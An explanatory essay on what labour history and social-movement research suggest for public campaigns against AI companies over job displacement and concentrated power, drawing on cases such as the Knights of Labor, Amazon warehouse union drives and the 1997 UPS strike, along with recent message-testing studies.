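# What labour and social movements teach about public campaigns against technology companies

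## What the campaigns contest and how movements are studied

A social movement is sustained collective action by people and organisations who want change but lack the power to get it through routine channels. A campaign is a narrower effort, a planned series of actions with a named target and a stated demand. American farmers built a movement against the railroads in the 1870s, and car workers built one against their employers in the 1930s. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have begun to campaign against the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their grievances range from electricity bills to copyright, but two have especially close parallels in the history of labour and business regulation. The first is concentration of power, in which a few companies or the people who run them gain economic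 and political control. The second is displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or programs.

### The two complaints

Workers are displaced when an employer buys a program that takes over their department's work, and they lose their jobs or the best part of them. Each of them loses a lot and knows it. They often share a building and an employer, and sometimes a union, and they can say what they want: notice, retraining, or a limit on what the program may do.

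Concentrated power is harder to tie to a specific event. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AI "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech" in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The institute argues that developers have improved their models largely by using more data and computing power, and that a few large firms own most of both. Those firms therefore profit from each round of improvement, even when a newcomer builds the model. In 2023, according to the institute, four young companies looked ready to disrupt the market. Two years later, its list of key players included only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, both backed by big technology firms. The report also describes a more everyday kind of power. Banks, employers and courts use automated systems to judge people, who often cannot see how the system works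 or contest the result.

The companies' defenders could argue that half a dozen rivals spending heavily against one another look more like competition than monopoly. The AI Now Institute itself describes the firms' power as inflated and open to disruption. Even if the complaint is entirely right, the harm is spread in small amounts across a great many people. It may be a slightly higher price, a refused loan, or a law that suits a company. The institute conceded that the industry is not widely seen as working against the public's interests. It attributed this partly to the attention that technical bias and human extinction receive, and partly to people who know about AI talking mostly to each other in elite, urban circles.

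### Who campaigns, and for what

Unions mostly want a say over how employers use AI. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 Economic Policy Institute brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends stronger bargaining rights through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. It cites contracts that already limit surveillance or protect against displacement. Unions are divided over the data centres that house AI computers, with blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly taking opposite sides, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*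 (2026).

AI-safety groups campaign mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants governments to agree to halt training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Such groups treat jobs and market power as secondary issues, if they raise them at all.

Local groups object to data centers near their homes. Citizens Action Coalition in Indiana has called for a moratorium on large new ones because of the burden on local resources and household costs. Memphis Community Against Pollution has fought the health effects of one that Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee. Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that these protests, rather than union action, are the most visible opposition to AI in the United States.

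Critics of corporate power, such as the AI Now Institute, have the broadest objections. They oppose the whole direction of large-scale AI under its current owners and want regulation that puts the burden of proof on the companies.

These aims overlap less than one might expect from campaigns with a shared target. A union could accept a powerful AI system under a good contract, while PauseAI could not. A neighbourhood group may count it as a victory if the data center is built in the next county instead, even though the company would be about as powerful as before.

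### Jobs in late 2026, and the forecasts

Machines do not yet appear to be causing mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). That rate makes the month look somewhat better than it was. Employers shed 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell because some 178,000 people left the labour force.

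*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with well over 150 million workers. The count includes only announced cuts, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that employers would have made anyway but justified by naming AI. Monthly numbers vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman weighed the layoffs against an estimated 319,000 above-trend construction jobs tied to data centers, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

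The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The economists call their findings descriptive rather than causal. That caution is justified because the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

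*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in one of those surveys in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment.

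The contrast between displacement and concentrated power is not clear-cut, because the best-documented form of displacement so far shares some of concentrated power's invisibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from dismissals. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired has no workplace where they could meet others in the same position, has no union to join, and may never learn that AI was involved.

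Forecasts go far beyond these measurements, and they disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. A year later Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). The two statements are compatible because Amodei was talking about the future and McCrory about the present. McCrory also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute working paper that models a wide range of outcomes to 2030. Its modest scenario adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

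Goldman's forecast matters to campaigners mainly for what it implies about timing. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI during the transition, assuming that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Briggs also found that firms have tended to automate in bad times. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk or machine operator held steady in expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If AI follows that pattern, the losses will arrive together during a slump, when it will be hard to tell which ones AI caused.

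### Concepts from movement research

A widespread grievance does not by itself produce a movement. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation, now known as the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who would gain from a collective effort can leave the work to others, so too few join. Suppose a law would be worth $1,000 to each of a million workers, and one worker's evening of campaigning raises its chance of passing by one in 100,000. That evening is worth $10,000 to the workers as a group but only one cent to the person who gives it up. Small groups with large stakes, such as a handful of AI companies facing regulation, have less of this problem. It is worst for complaints like concentrated power, where each person's share of the harm is small. Many people still join movements out of conviction or loyalty to friends, so free-riding makes movements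 harder to build but does not always prevent them.

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald set out the theory of resource mobilisation, which shifted attention from grievances to means. They argued that discontent is common in most societies and explains little about when movements arise, while money, staff, time and existing organisations explain more. Seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centers in their own area, according to a Gallup poll that Mills Rodrigo cites, but somebody has to pay organisers and keep membership lists before those people act together. Needing money can be awkward for campaigners, because whoever supplies it may also want to choose the demand.

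Others, including Doug McAdam in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982) and Sidney Tarrow in *Power in Movement* (1994), looked at the politics around a movement. They developed the idea of political opportunity, which refers to changes that make success more likely, such as a realigning election, a split among the powerful or a new ally in office. McAdam studied the American civil rights movement, which gained an opening as cotton farming declined and Black Americans moved to northern states where they could vote and candidates had reason to court them. The weakness of the idea is that an opportunity is much easier to identify after a movement has won than before. The related field of framing theory covers how movements describe a problem and whom they blame for it.

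In a 2000 article, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from being organised in unions, parties or other groups, and a union's strike fund is one example. Structural power comes from workers' place in production or from being hard to replace. Electricians in Northern Virginia, where the data-centre boom has let one union local take on hundreds of new apprentices, have this kind of power because their skills are scarce. Beverly Silver built on the distinction in *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of labour unrest around the world since 1870.

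This complicates Goldman's finding about recessions. A recession that made displacement visible would also leave more people looking for work, making those still employed easier to replace. Anger would then rise as workers' structural power fell, whether or not an AI system could do a striker's job.

### Why lessons from history are uncertain

*The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) holds up labour struggles and grassroots coalitions as a path for campaigners against AI to follow. Andrea Dehlendorf, who has organised casino, Walmart and Amazon workers over three decades, wrote in *Will AI upend or reinforce the neoliberal order?* that the most effective campaigns tied workers' economic demands to a challenge to their employers' concentrated power. If that is right, campaigns against AI companies should also combine economic demands with a challenge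 to the companies' power.

It may be right, but it rests on one organiser's memory of campaigns that worked. Testing it would also require examining campaigns that joined the two demands and failed. Most popular history of movements has the same gap, because people remember the movements that won. If eight in ten famous victories involved a mass march, that would not be evidence that marching helps unless we also knew what share of defeats involved one. Few studies go as far as *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), in which the sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem by drawing a sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, many of them long forgotten.

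Even a well-documented case can be hard to explain. In 1980 the Italian carmaker Fiat, which had spent years installing robots in its Turin factory, ordered tens of thousands of layoffs. Italian unions, then among the most militant in Europe, went on strike, but the strike collapsed after about a month. Burns (2025), in *Labor Unions Can Counterbalance the Big Tech Oligarchy*, lists several circumstances. Managers split the unions by offering better terms to workers who left voluntarily. White-collar staff marched against the strike in a country tired of political violence. Fiat also faced strong competition from American and Japanese carmakers. The historian Matt Myers adds that the European left was losing faith that history was on the workers' side. Burns found no fully satisfying account of the collapse and doubts that it yields specific lessons. Car plants are also a poor guide to other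 workplaces, although business schools have written about them extensively.

Sometimes the outcome itself is unknown. Sweden's government had companies set aside 10% of their 1984 profits for research and training on new technology, with joint committees of managers and employees deciding how to spend the money. Burns reports no easy way to tell how well the scheme worked, though it sounds like a model for sharing the gains from AI.

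A campaign's success is also weak evidence that its demand was good. The Anti-Saloon League was among the most effective pressure groups in American history. It helped win a constitutional amendment that banned making and selling alcohol from 1920, but the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

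## Recruiting members and keeping them

A worker deciding whether to join a union usually wants to know who else has joined. An employer can easily dismiss one striker but will find it much harder to dismiss a thousand, so joining is safer when many others strike. Those who keep working still get any raise the strikers win, but staying out becomes awkward. Biggs (2003), in *Positive Feedback in Collective Mobilization*, adds that strikers punish holdouts with shunning and sometimes violence. Once the first workers have joined, each recruit therefore makes the next one easier to find.

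### A model of joining

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, made this idea precise. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will act. Imagine 100 people in a square where a riot may start. One has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

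If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first window still breaks, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and there is only one. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

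How far the action spreads depends on where the gap is. If someone with threshold 51 had replaced the person with threshold 50, the riot would have stopped at 50 people. Granovetter's general rule is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group taking part at time t and F gives the share of people whose thresholds are at or below that level. Growth stops when the two shares are equal.

Thresholds depend on risk as well as conviction. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues beside them before striking than teachers with tenure, so a rule against dismissing strikers could lead more teachers to strike without changing anyone's opinion. Thresholds also make polls a poor guide to recruitment. Most Americans may oppose a data center in their area, but a poll showing this does not measure whether anyone would join a campaign that had only one member.

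Real people do not follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members occasionally act too early or hold back by chance. In fairly willing groups of 1,000, everyone joined within ten rounds, whereas average participation had been 26% with exact thresholds. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. They concluded that leaders of a small group need its boldest members present, while leaders of a large and enthusiastic group can wait for somebody to start. These are simulations, though, and an organiser cannot know a person's threshold in advance.

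### The Knights of Labor and the craft unions

The Knights of Labor, founded in 1869, took in almost any worker, skilled or unskilled. It had Black members and 246 local assemblies organised by women, according to the Labor History Resource Project's *Knights of Labor History and Geography 1869-1899*, but it also campaigned to keep Chinese workers out of the country. Ten people were enough to start an assembly. By its end, the order had reached half of all American places with more than 1,000 inhabitants, according to the Labor and Working-Class History Association's *Remembering and Mapping the Knights of Labor* (2019).

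The Knights of Labor gained much of its membership within a few months. Biggs found that almost half a million people joined in the first six months of 1886. The order had 730,000 members that year, according to a Macmillan history textbook, though the Labor History Resource Project puts the peak closer to a million.

Biggs found evidence against the usual explanation for the surge, which is that the Knights had beaten the railroads. The Social Welfare History Project's *Knights of Labor*, for example, credits strike victories in 1882 and 1885. The most celebrated of these was a settlement with Jay Gould's Wabash railway in September 1885, but Biggs found that people at the time did not regard it as a notable victory. Newspapers were soon reporting that replacements had taken the strikers' jobs. Unemployment and elections do not account for the surge either. Biggs's statistical model of strikes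 from 1881 to 1936 predicts a slightly below-average year for 1886.

Biggs argues instead that workers joined because other workers were joining, and the Chicago records fit Granovetter's model well. Skilled craftsmen, who were hard to replace, organised first. Half of the organisations of the lowest-paid workers began in the last three months of the surge. At the end of 1885, barely a few hundred of the 20,000 people employed in the city's meatpacking plants belonged to any organisation. Around the start of May 1886, thousands of them went on strike and formed assemblies within about a week. Recruiters may also have reached unskilled workers later, but the speed at which these workers organised surprised activists at the time.

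A plan to enforce an eight-hour day from May 1 drew people in, although the order's national leaders opposed it. About 40,000 Chicago workers belonged to labour organisations on that day, and more than 100,000 took part. Many were new to labour action and thought they could get anything. Employees of one furniture maker demanded the equivalent of a 50% rise in hourly pay, and several hundred of them ended up on strike or locked out.

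Employers then counterattacked. The Encyclopedia of Chicago describes a crushing defeat in the packinghouses that autumn, and government repression after the Haymarket bombing, which killed police officers at a labour rally in May. Of 116 assemblies founded in Chicago in 1886, 61% had lapsed by 1887 and 80% by 1888. In Canada, quarrels over whether to rely on elections, strikes or arbitration also paralysed the order, according to the Canadian Museum of History. National membership had fallen to 100,000 by 1890, according to *Knights of Labor*. Just as new members had attracted others, each departure gave the remaining members less reason to stay.

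The American Federation of Labor (AFL), which Samuel Gompers founded in 1886, had 138,000 members that year. Its unions recruited skilled workers such as machinists and struck for immediate gains in pay and conditions. Many of the unions charged high dues to fund strikes and to provide sickness and death benefits. Only members received those benefits, so workers who left lost them. Olson called such rewards selective incentives and considered them the main remedy for free riding. The AFL had around 1.7 million members by 1904.

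The AFL's members were harder to replace than packinghouse labourers, and might have survived the employers' attack however quickly they had joined. Their survival therefore doesn't prove that slow growth lasts longer than fast growth. The federation stayed stable by leaving out most factory workers, and many of its unions barred Black workers.

### Mobilising and organising

Mobilising means getting people who already agree to take a single action, for example by emailing 50,000 supporters to ask them to sign a petition. Organising means recruiting people who are not yet involved and training them to lead others. An organiser might spend a month persuading a sceptical nurse to speak for her ward.

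In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han compared more and less active local chapters of two national associations. Some of the less active chapters depended on a few overworked volunteers, while others asked many people for small favours. The most active chapters also asked for small favours, but they gave members real responsibility, had them work together and coached them. Han picked chapters that already differed in activity, so the comparison describes active chapters more reliably than it explains why they were active.

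Jane McAlevey, a union organiser and scholar who died in 2024, set out a procedure for organising, most fully in *No Shortcuts* (2016). Organisers start by mapping the workplace. They obtain a complete list of employees, sort it by department and shift, work out who talks to whom, and record where each person stands on the union.

Next, organisers look for the people other workers trust by asking whom they turn to when something goes wrong. The same few names come up. These people are often not the union's loudest supporters, and some oppose it. Organisers talk to them one at a time, then test whether they chose correctly by asking each one to get most of a shift to sign something within days. McAlevey calls someone who is keen but cannot do this an activist, not a leader.

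The union then runs what McAlevey called structure tests. Workers sign a petition that the employer will see, or all wear the same sticker on the same day, or put their photographs on a public poster. Organisers count the results by department and return to any department where fewer than half took part. McAlevey wanted support well above a bare majority before a vote, because unions lose some support once the employer campaigns against them. She wanted around 90% before a strike.

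A test of this kind also helps recruit people. If a petition has 600 names on it, a worker who was waiting for 500 others to sign can see that it is safe to join them. A union that collects support in secret loses this benefit.

The method is slow and needs a workforce that stays long enough to be mapped. Most of the evidence comes from McAlevey's own campaigns and a few selected cases, several of them in schools and nursing homes, where staff are hard to replace. One exception is a pork plant in Tar Heel, North Carolina, where the union lost elections in 1994 and 1997 and won in 2008.

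### Two Amazon warehouses

In April 2021 workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, voted against joining the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union by 1,798 to 738. Only about one in eight of the roughly 5,800 eligible workers voted for the union. Within days, McAlevey criticised the campaign in *The Nation*. She wrote that the union had started without a proper list of workers, since it at first believed the warehouse employed 1,500 people. Its organisers had concentrated on meeting workers at the plant gates instead of visiting them at home, and had brought in famous supporters before showing that a majority of workers would back the union publicly. The union could answer that it was campaigning during the pandemic and that Amazon required workers to attend meetings against it. Federal officials agreed that Amazon had interfered and ordered a second vote. In 2022 the union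 trailed by only 993 to 875, with more than 400 ballots in dispute, and in late 2024 a labour judge ordered a third vote.

On April 1, 2022, a day after the initial count in the Bessemer rerun, workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, New York, won a union election by 2,654 votes to 2,131. Chris Smalls, whom Amazon had dismissed in 2020, had founded the Amazon Labor Union with colleagues who still worked there. For months, they talked to workers in the break rooms and handed out food at the bus stop. This was close to McAlevey's idea of workers persuading workers they know. But they departed from her approach by requesting the election with signatures from only about three in ten employees, near the legal minimum. They won with the votes of about a third of those eligible.

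That was enough to win an election, but getting a contract takes more. American law requires an employer to bargain with a certified union but imposes no fine for refusing. Amazon contested the result and did not bargain. The same year, the union lost votes at a second Staten Island building and at a warehouse near Albany. It split into factions and, in June 2024, joined the much larger Teamsters. Three years after the victory, JFK8's workers still had no contract. McAlevey's demand for a large majority looks excessive for winning a vote, but more reasonable if workers must later shut down the warehouse to get a contract.

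Amazon also has high turnover, which *The New York Times* calculated in 2021 at about 150% a year among hourly workers. Organisers' maps of who works in a warehouse therefore go out of date within months, and some of the people who voted for the union have left before bargaining begins.

### Crowds that arrive early

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that online tools have changed the order in which movements develop. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, money and a sound system, and by doing this work together they became a group that could settle disagreements. Today a few people can fill a square without that preparation. Tufekci's main example is Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013. When the Turkish government offered to talk, the protesters had no agreed way to choose negotiators or to accept an offer. Tufekci calls the result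 a tactical freeze, in which the crowd repeats the action that brought it together because it cannot decide on another.

The Chicago Knights had the same trouble without the internet, so the tools cannot be the whole cause. Mark and Paul Engler were more hopeful in *This Is an Uprising* (2016), arguing that movements can absorb a sudden crowd if they have training and a structure ready for it. Labour history partly supports them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, whom Biggs quotes, observed that union membership usually grows in jumps. The United Auto Workers gained hundreds of thousands of members in the year after its 1937 victory over General Motors, and kept most of them. Unlike the Knights, it had a signed agreement with the company and a new federal law behind it.

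In a more recent case, baristas at a Starbucks in Buffalo, New York, voted 19 to 8 for a union in December 2021, and workers at hundreds of other stores then petitioned for votes of their own (Reiber, Chator and colleagues, *Organizing in the Digital Age*, 2026). The workers depended on online tools because they were scattered across small shops. Their union has lasted, but four years after the Buffalo vote it still had no first contract.

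Reiber and colleagues interviewed 17 American workers about organising over services such as WhatsApp and Slack. The workers found the tools indispensable, but said they received too many messages and had difficulty building trust and agreement. Online tools do little by themselves for a group whose members are passive. When UNISON, one of Britain's largest unions, set up websites as "virtual branches" in 2008, participation hardly changed.

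### Technology workers

The people who build AI products could matter to both campaigns, because they know the systems and some of them are hard to replace. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, including engineers, customer-support staff and warehouse workers. Several said their colleagues paid too much attention to software and security and too little to each other. One engineer advised organising through one-to-one conversations, a skill the job does not teach. Others had mapped their workplaces much as McAlevey recommends. Some workers became willing to support a union only after seeing colleagues do so on Slack.

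Layoffs both helped and hurt recruitment, because they made people want protection but also made them afraid of being laid off next. At one company, management followed layoffs by offering every remaining employee money to leave. Most accepted, including the organisers, and the union dissolved. Elsewhere, a buyer took on a firm's staff as new hires and did not have to recognise their union. One interviewee said that investors withdrew their money once a campaign became public, and that managers then warned staff that voting for the union could put the company out of business.

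Sum and colleagues found their interviewees through social media, flyers and personal contacts, and most were full-time employees of technology companies, so the study cannot show how common any of this is. Three of the four researchers had been active in union campaigns. The team withheld some findings that employers might use.

The buyout is the most worrying of these stories for people displaced by AI. An employer that is replacing staff with software doesn't need to defeat a union if it can pay the members to leave. McAlevey's method also falls short here because it starts from a list of employees, which leaves out young workers who were never hired.

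### The size of the AI campaigns

Campaigners against concentrated power have no payroll to map. In 2025 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, assessed the groups campaigning about AI. In *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that these groups were few, concentrated in the Global North, and divided over strategy between those working on present harms and those worried about extinction. Civic safety initiatives received less than 0.1% of global AI funding, though companies invest so much in AI that almost any group of critics would look tiny beside them. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the report called most advocacy "insider-focused" and cut off from public energy.

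In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), the lab listed what a larger movement would need: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political opening. It noted that Greta Thunberg began alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 and inspired millions of students to strike, but also that the climate movement had by then spent decades building grassroots groups. The list does not include a way of keeping recruits, which the Knights lacked in 1886 even though they had most of the five.

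Little seems to have changed by 2026. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that almost no major AI-safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building, and that PauseAI was long the only exception. PauseAI's American director, Holly Elmore, has said that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting. If she is right, the group will have to recruit people who came to the subject for other reasons.

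Some people in AI safety would rather not build a popular movement. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warns that safety advocates would create a force they cannot control, and expects such a movement to end up with crude or unworkable proposals. The leaders of the Knights of Labor lost control in this way when new members took up the eight-hour strike against their wishes. PauseAI US tries to limit the risk by requiring members to accept its proposed solutions, whatever their worry about AI. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, told Transformer that many experts underestimate how well the public can understand a complicated subject, but she considered the fear of political polarisation a more reasonable objection.

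## How movements define the problem and the demand

People who share a complaint can still disagree about who caused it and what would put it right. A frame is an account of a problem and the case for acting on it. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide building one into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to get it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to take part, because they can accept the diagnosis and the remedy without acting.

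Tenants in a cold building, for example, might say that the landlord has neglected the boiler and ask the city to fine him. To get their neighbours to come to the hearing, they would add that it is on Tuesday and that the tenants next door won at their own hearing last winter.

Each task can fail separately. American campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1980s agreed about the danger but disagreed about its cause, with some blaming the defence industry or capitalism and others blaming runaway technology or the Soviet Union. Benford's study of these campaigners also found that activists who dwelt on how severe and urgent the threat was became less confident that they could do anything about it. They kept going by appealing to duty.

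Benford and Snow expect a frame to catch on when its claims fit events that people can see, when people trust the speaker, and when the problem resembles something in their own lives. Disarmament groups put a former admiral on their platforms to gain credibility. Much of this is still hypothesis. Benford (1997) complained that the field lacked systematic empirical studies, and few researchers have examined frames that failed. The three tasks are more useful for finding what a campaign has left out than for predicting whether it will win.

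### The eight-hour day

The demand for an eight-hour working day covered all three tasks. Labour reformers in several countries used versions of the slogan "eight hours for work, eight hours for rest, eight hours for what we will", an idea that historians usually trace to the Welsh mill owner Robert Owen in 1817. The diagnosis was that employers, many of whom required ten hours or more, were taking time that belonged to their workers. The remedy was a limit that anybody with a clock could check. The motive was the last eight hours, which workers could spend as they chose, whether at church, in a beer garden or with a book.

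The slogan also suited people who disagreed about economics. Ira Steward, a Boston machinist, argued that workers with more leisure would want more goods and insist on higher wages. Other supporters expected shorter days to spread the available work among more people, including those whom machines had displaced. In 1884 a small federation of craft unions, the forerunner of the AFL, set a deadline by resolving that eight hours would be a legal day's work from May 1, 1886. Chicago's new recruits walked out on that date.

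The eight-hour slogan did not mention pay. A worker whose day was cut from ten hours to eight would lose a fifth of the day's wage if the hourly rate stayed the same, or gain a 25% hourly rise if the daily wage did. When Congress gave federal labourers and mechanics an eight-hour day in 1868, some government departments cut their daily pay to match, and President Grant ordered them to stop in 1869. Illinois passed an eight-hour law in 1867 but let employers contract for longer days, and a strike in Chicago to enforce it failed.

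Members can also take a frame further than their leaders want. Benford and Snow cite Babb's study of American labour between 1866 and 1886, which found that this could make the movement unstable. This happened to the Knights of Labor in the spring of 1886.

National law did not follow until 1938, when the Fair Labor Standards Act began to phase in a 40-hour week with extra pay for longer hours. Crowds had marched under the slogan 52 years earlier, so its wording cannot explain why the law came when it did.

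### The UPS strike of 1997

In August 1997 about 185,000 members of the Teamsters union stopped work at the parcel company UPS for 15 days. Their main grievance was the company's growing use of part-time staff. Labor Notes' *The 1997 UPS Strike* reports that 83% of the 46,300 workers UPS hired between 1993 and 1997 were part-timers on $8 an hour. Full-timers earned $19.95 an hour, and part-timers' pay had not risen since 1982, according to *The UPS Victory and Beyond*.

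In the 1997 UPS strike, the Teamsters chose the slogan "Part-Time America Won't Work". It presented the dispute as an example of a problem many Americans knew from their own jobs or their children's, rather than as a disagreement over one company's pay scales. The union paired this broad problem with a specific demand, that UPS combine 20,000 part-time jobs into 10,000 full-time ones. It also relied on drivers, whom the public already trusted, to carry its message. They walked their usual routes with leaflets and window signs for their customers, according to Teamsters for Democratic Union's *How the 1997 UPS Strike Was Won*, an account by a reform group inside the union.

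Newspaper columnists took up the wider story. In These Times' *20 Years On, What the UPS Strike Can Teach Us* reports that Bob Herbert of *The New York Times* described the strike as a revolt against the way powerful corporations treated workers. A right-wing columnist at the *Chicago Sun-Times* wrote that it was time to share some of the prosperity.

Gallup found that Americans favoured the 1997 UPS strikers over the company by 55% to 27%, as Fortune (2018) reported. When air traffic controllers struck in 1981, the public sided with the government by 52% to 29%, according to Social Policy's *Labor Nationalism, Ron Carey, and the Teamsters UPS Strike in 1997*. Comparing the two strikes exaggerates the slogan's effect. The controllers were federal employees who were breaking the law, and they disrupted people's flights. The UPS strike most directly affected business owners, Fortune noted,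 at a time when few households were waiting for online orders.

UPS agreed to create the 10,000 full-time jobs, raise pensions by as much as 50%, and leave the union's pension plan alone. A huge gap between part-time and full-time hourly pay remained, according to Against the Current's *What's on the Line in the UPS Strike?*. The chief economist of Merrill Lynch called the strike "probably a public relations victory" for the Teamsters, which International Socialist Review's *The return of the two-sided class war* (1997) treated as an attempt to play down the result. The union had won more than a public relations victory, and it had done so by shutting down the company's deliveries as well as by being popular. *The UPS Victory and Beyond* argues that the company misjudged its workers' loyalty, the public's attitude, and the prospects of government intervention.

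The precise demand proved useful later. In 1998 UPS refused to create the first of the new jobs, saying it had lost business, but in 2000 an arbitrator ordered the company to create them. A promise to "reduce reliance on part-time work" would have been much harder to enforce.

### Tests of messages about AI

Campaigners against AI companies can define the problem in several ways, and researchers have begun to compare them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times. Every question showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling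 and which the least, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

Jobs came first on average, and messages about children also did very well, with less variation than any other theme. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Wording still mattered, and one message about mental health, in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Three messages are a small sample for judging a theme.

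Forcing people to choose stops them from calling everything important, but it also makes the scores only relative. If none of the 18 messages appealed to a respondent, one of them would still score highest.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab released the results of a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms, and the lab scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are best read as a ranking, not as the percentage of people who would act. The lab's earlier funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, described a plan to split the sample between different harms and measure both intentions and actions, such as signing a petition or joining a group. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation,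 so the trial recorded some action as well as stated willingness.

The two tests gave similar results on extinction but seem to differ on jobs, which came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. This is partly because the American test had no environmental message. If one of its 18 messages had been about data centers and water, jobs might have lost there too. The British test covered relationships but not the specific worry about children and AI companions.

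The two tests also asked people to do different things. Picking the most compelling of four sentences shows which danger strikes a person most, while deciding whether to act on a danger also depends on whether the person thinks acting would help. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest why this matters. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The British design comes closer to measuring what a campaign needs to know, although signing a petition during a survey takes less effort than most political acts.

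### Worry and action

Polls show the same gap. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Saying "concerned" takes no effort once a pollster has brought up the subject, but a campaign has to compete with everything else a person might do that evening.

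Research on climate change suggests one way to narrow the gap. Of the messages that researchers tested, the most effective described successful collective action, such as youth demonstrations in support of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (Stanford University, 2026). If the same is true of AI, a group may gain more by telling people about a contract that a union won than by making the danger sound worse. That would fit what Benford saw among the disarmament activists.

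Campaigners who focus on present harms worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased software and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms.

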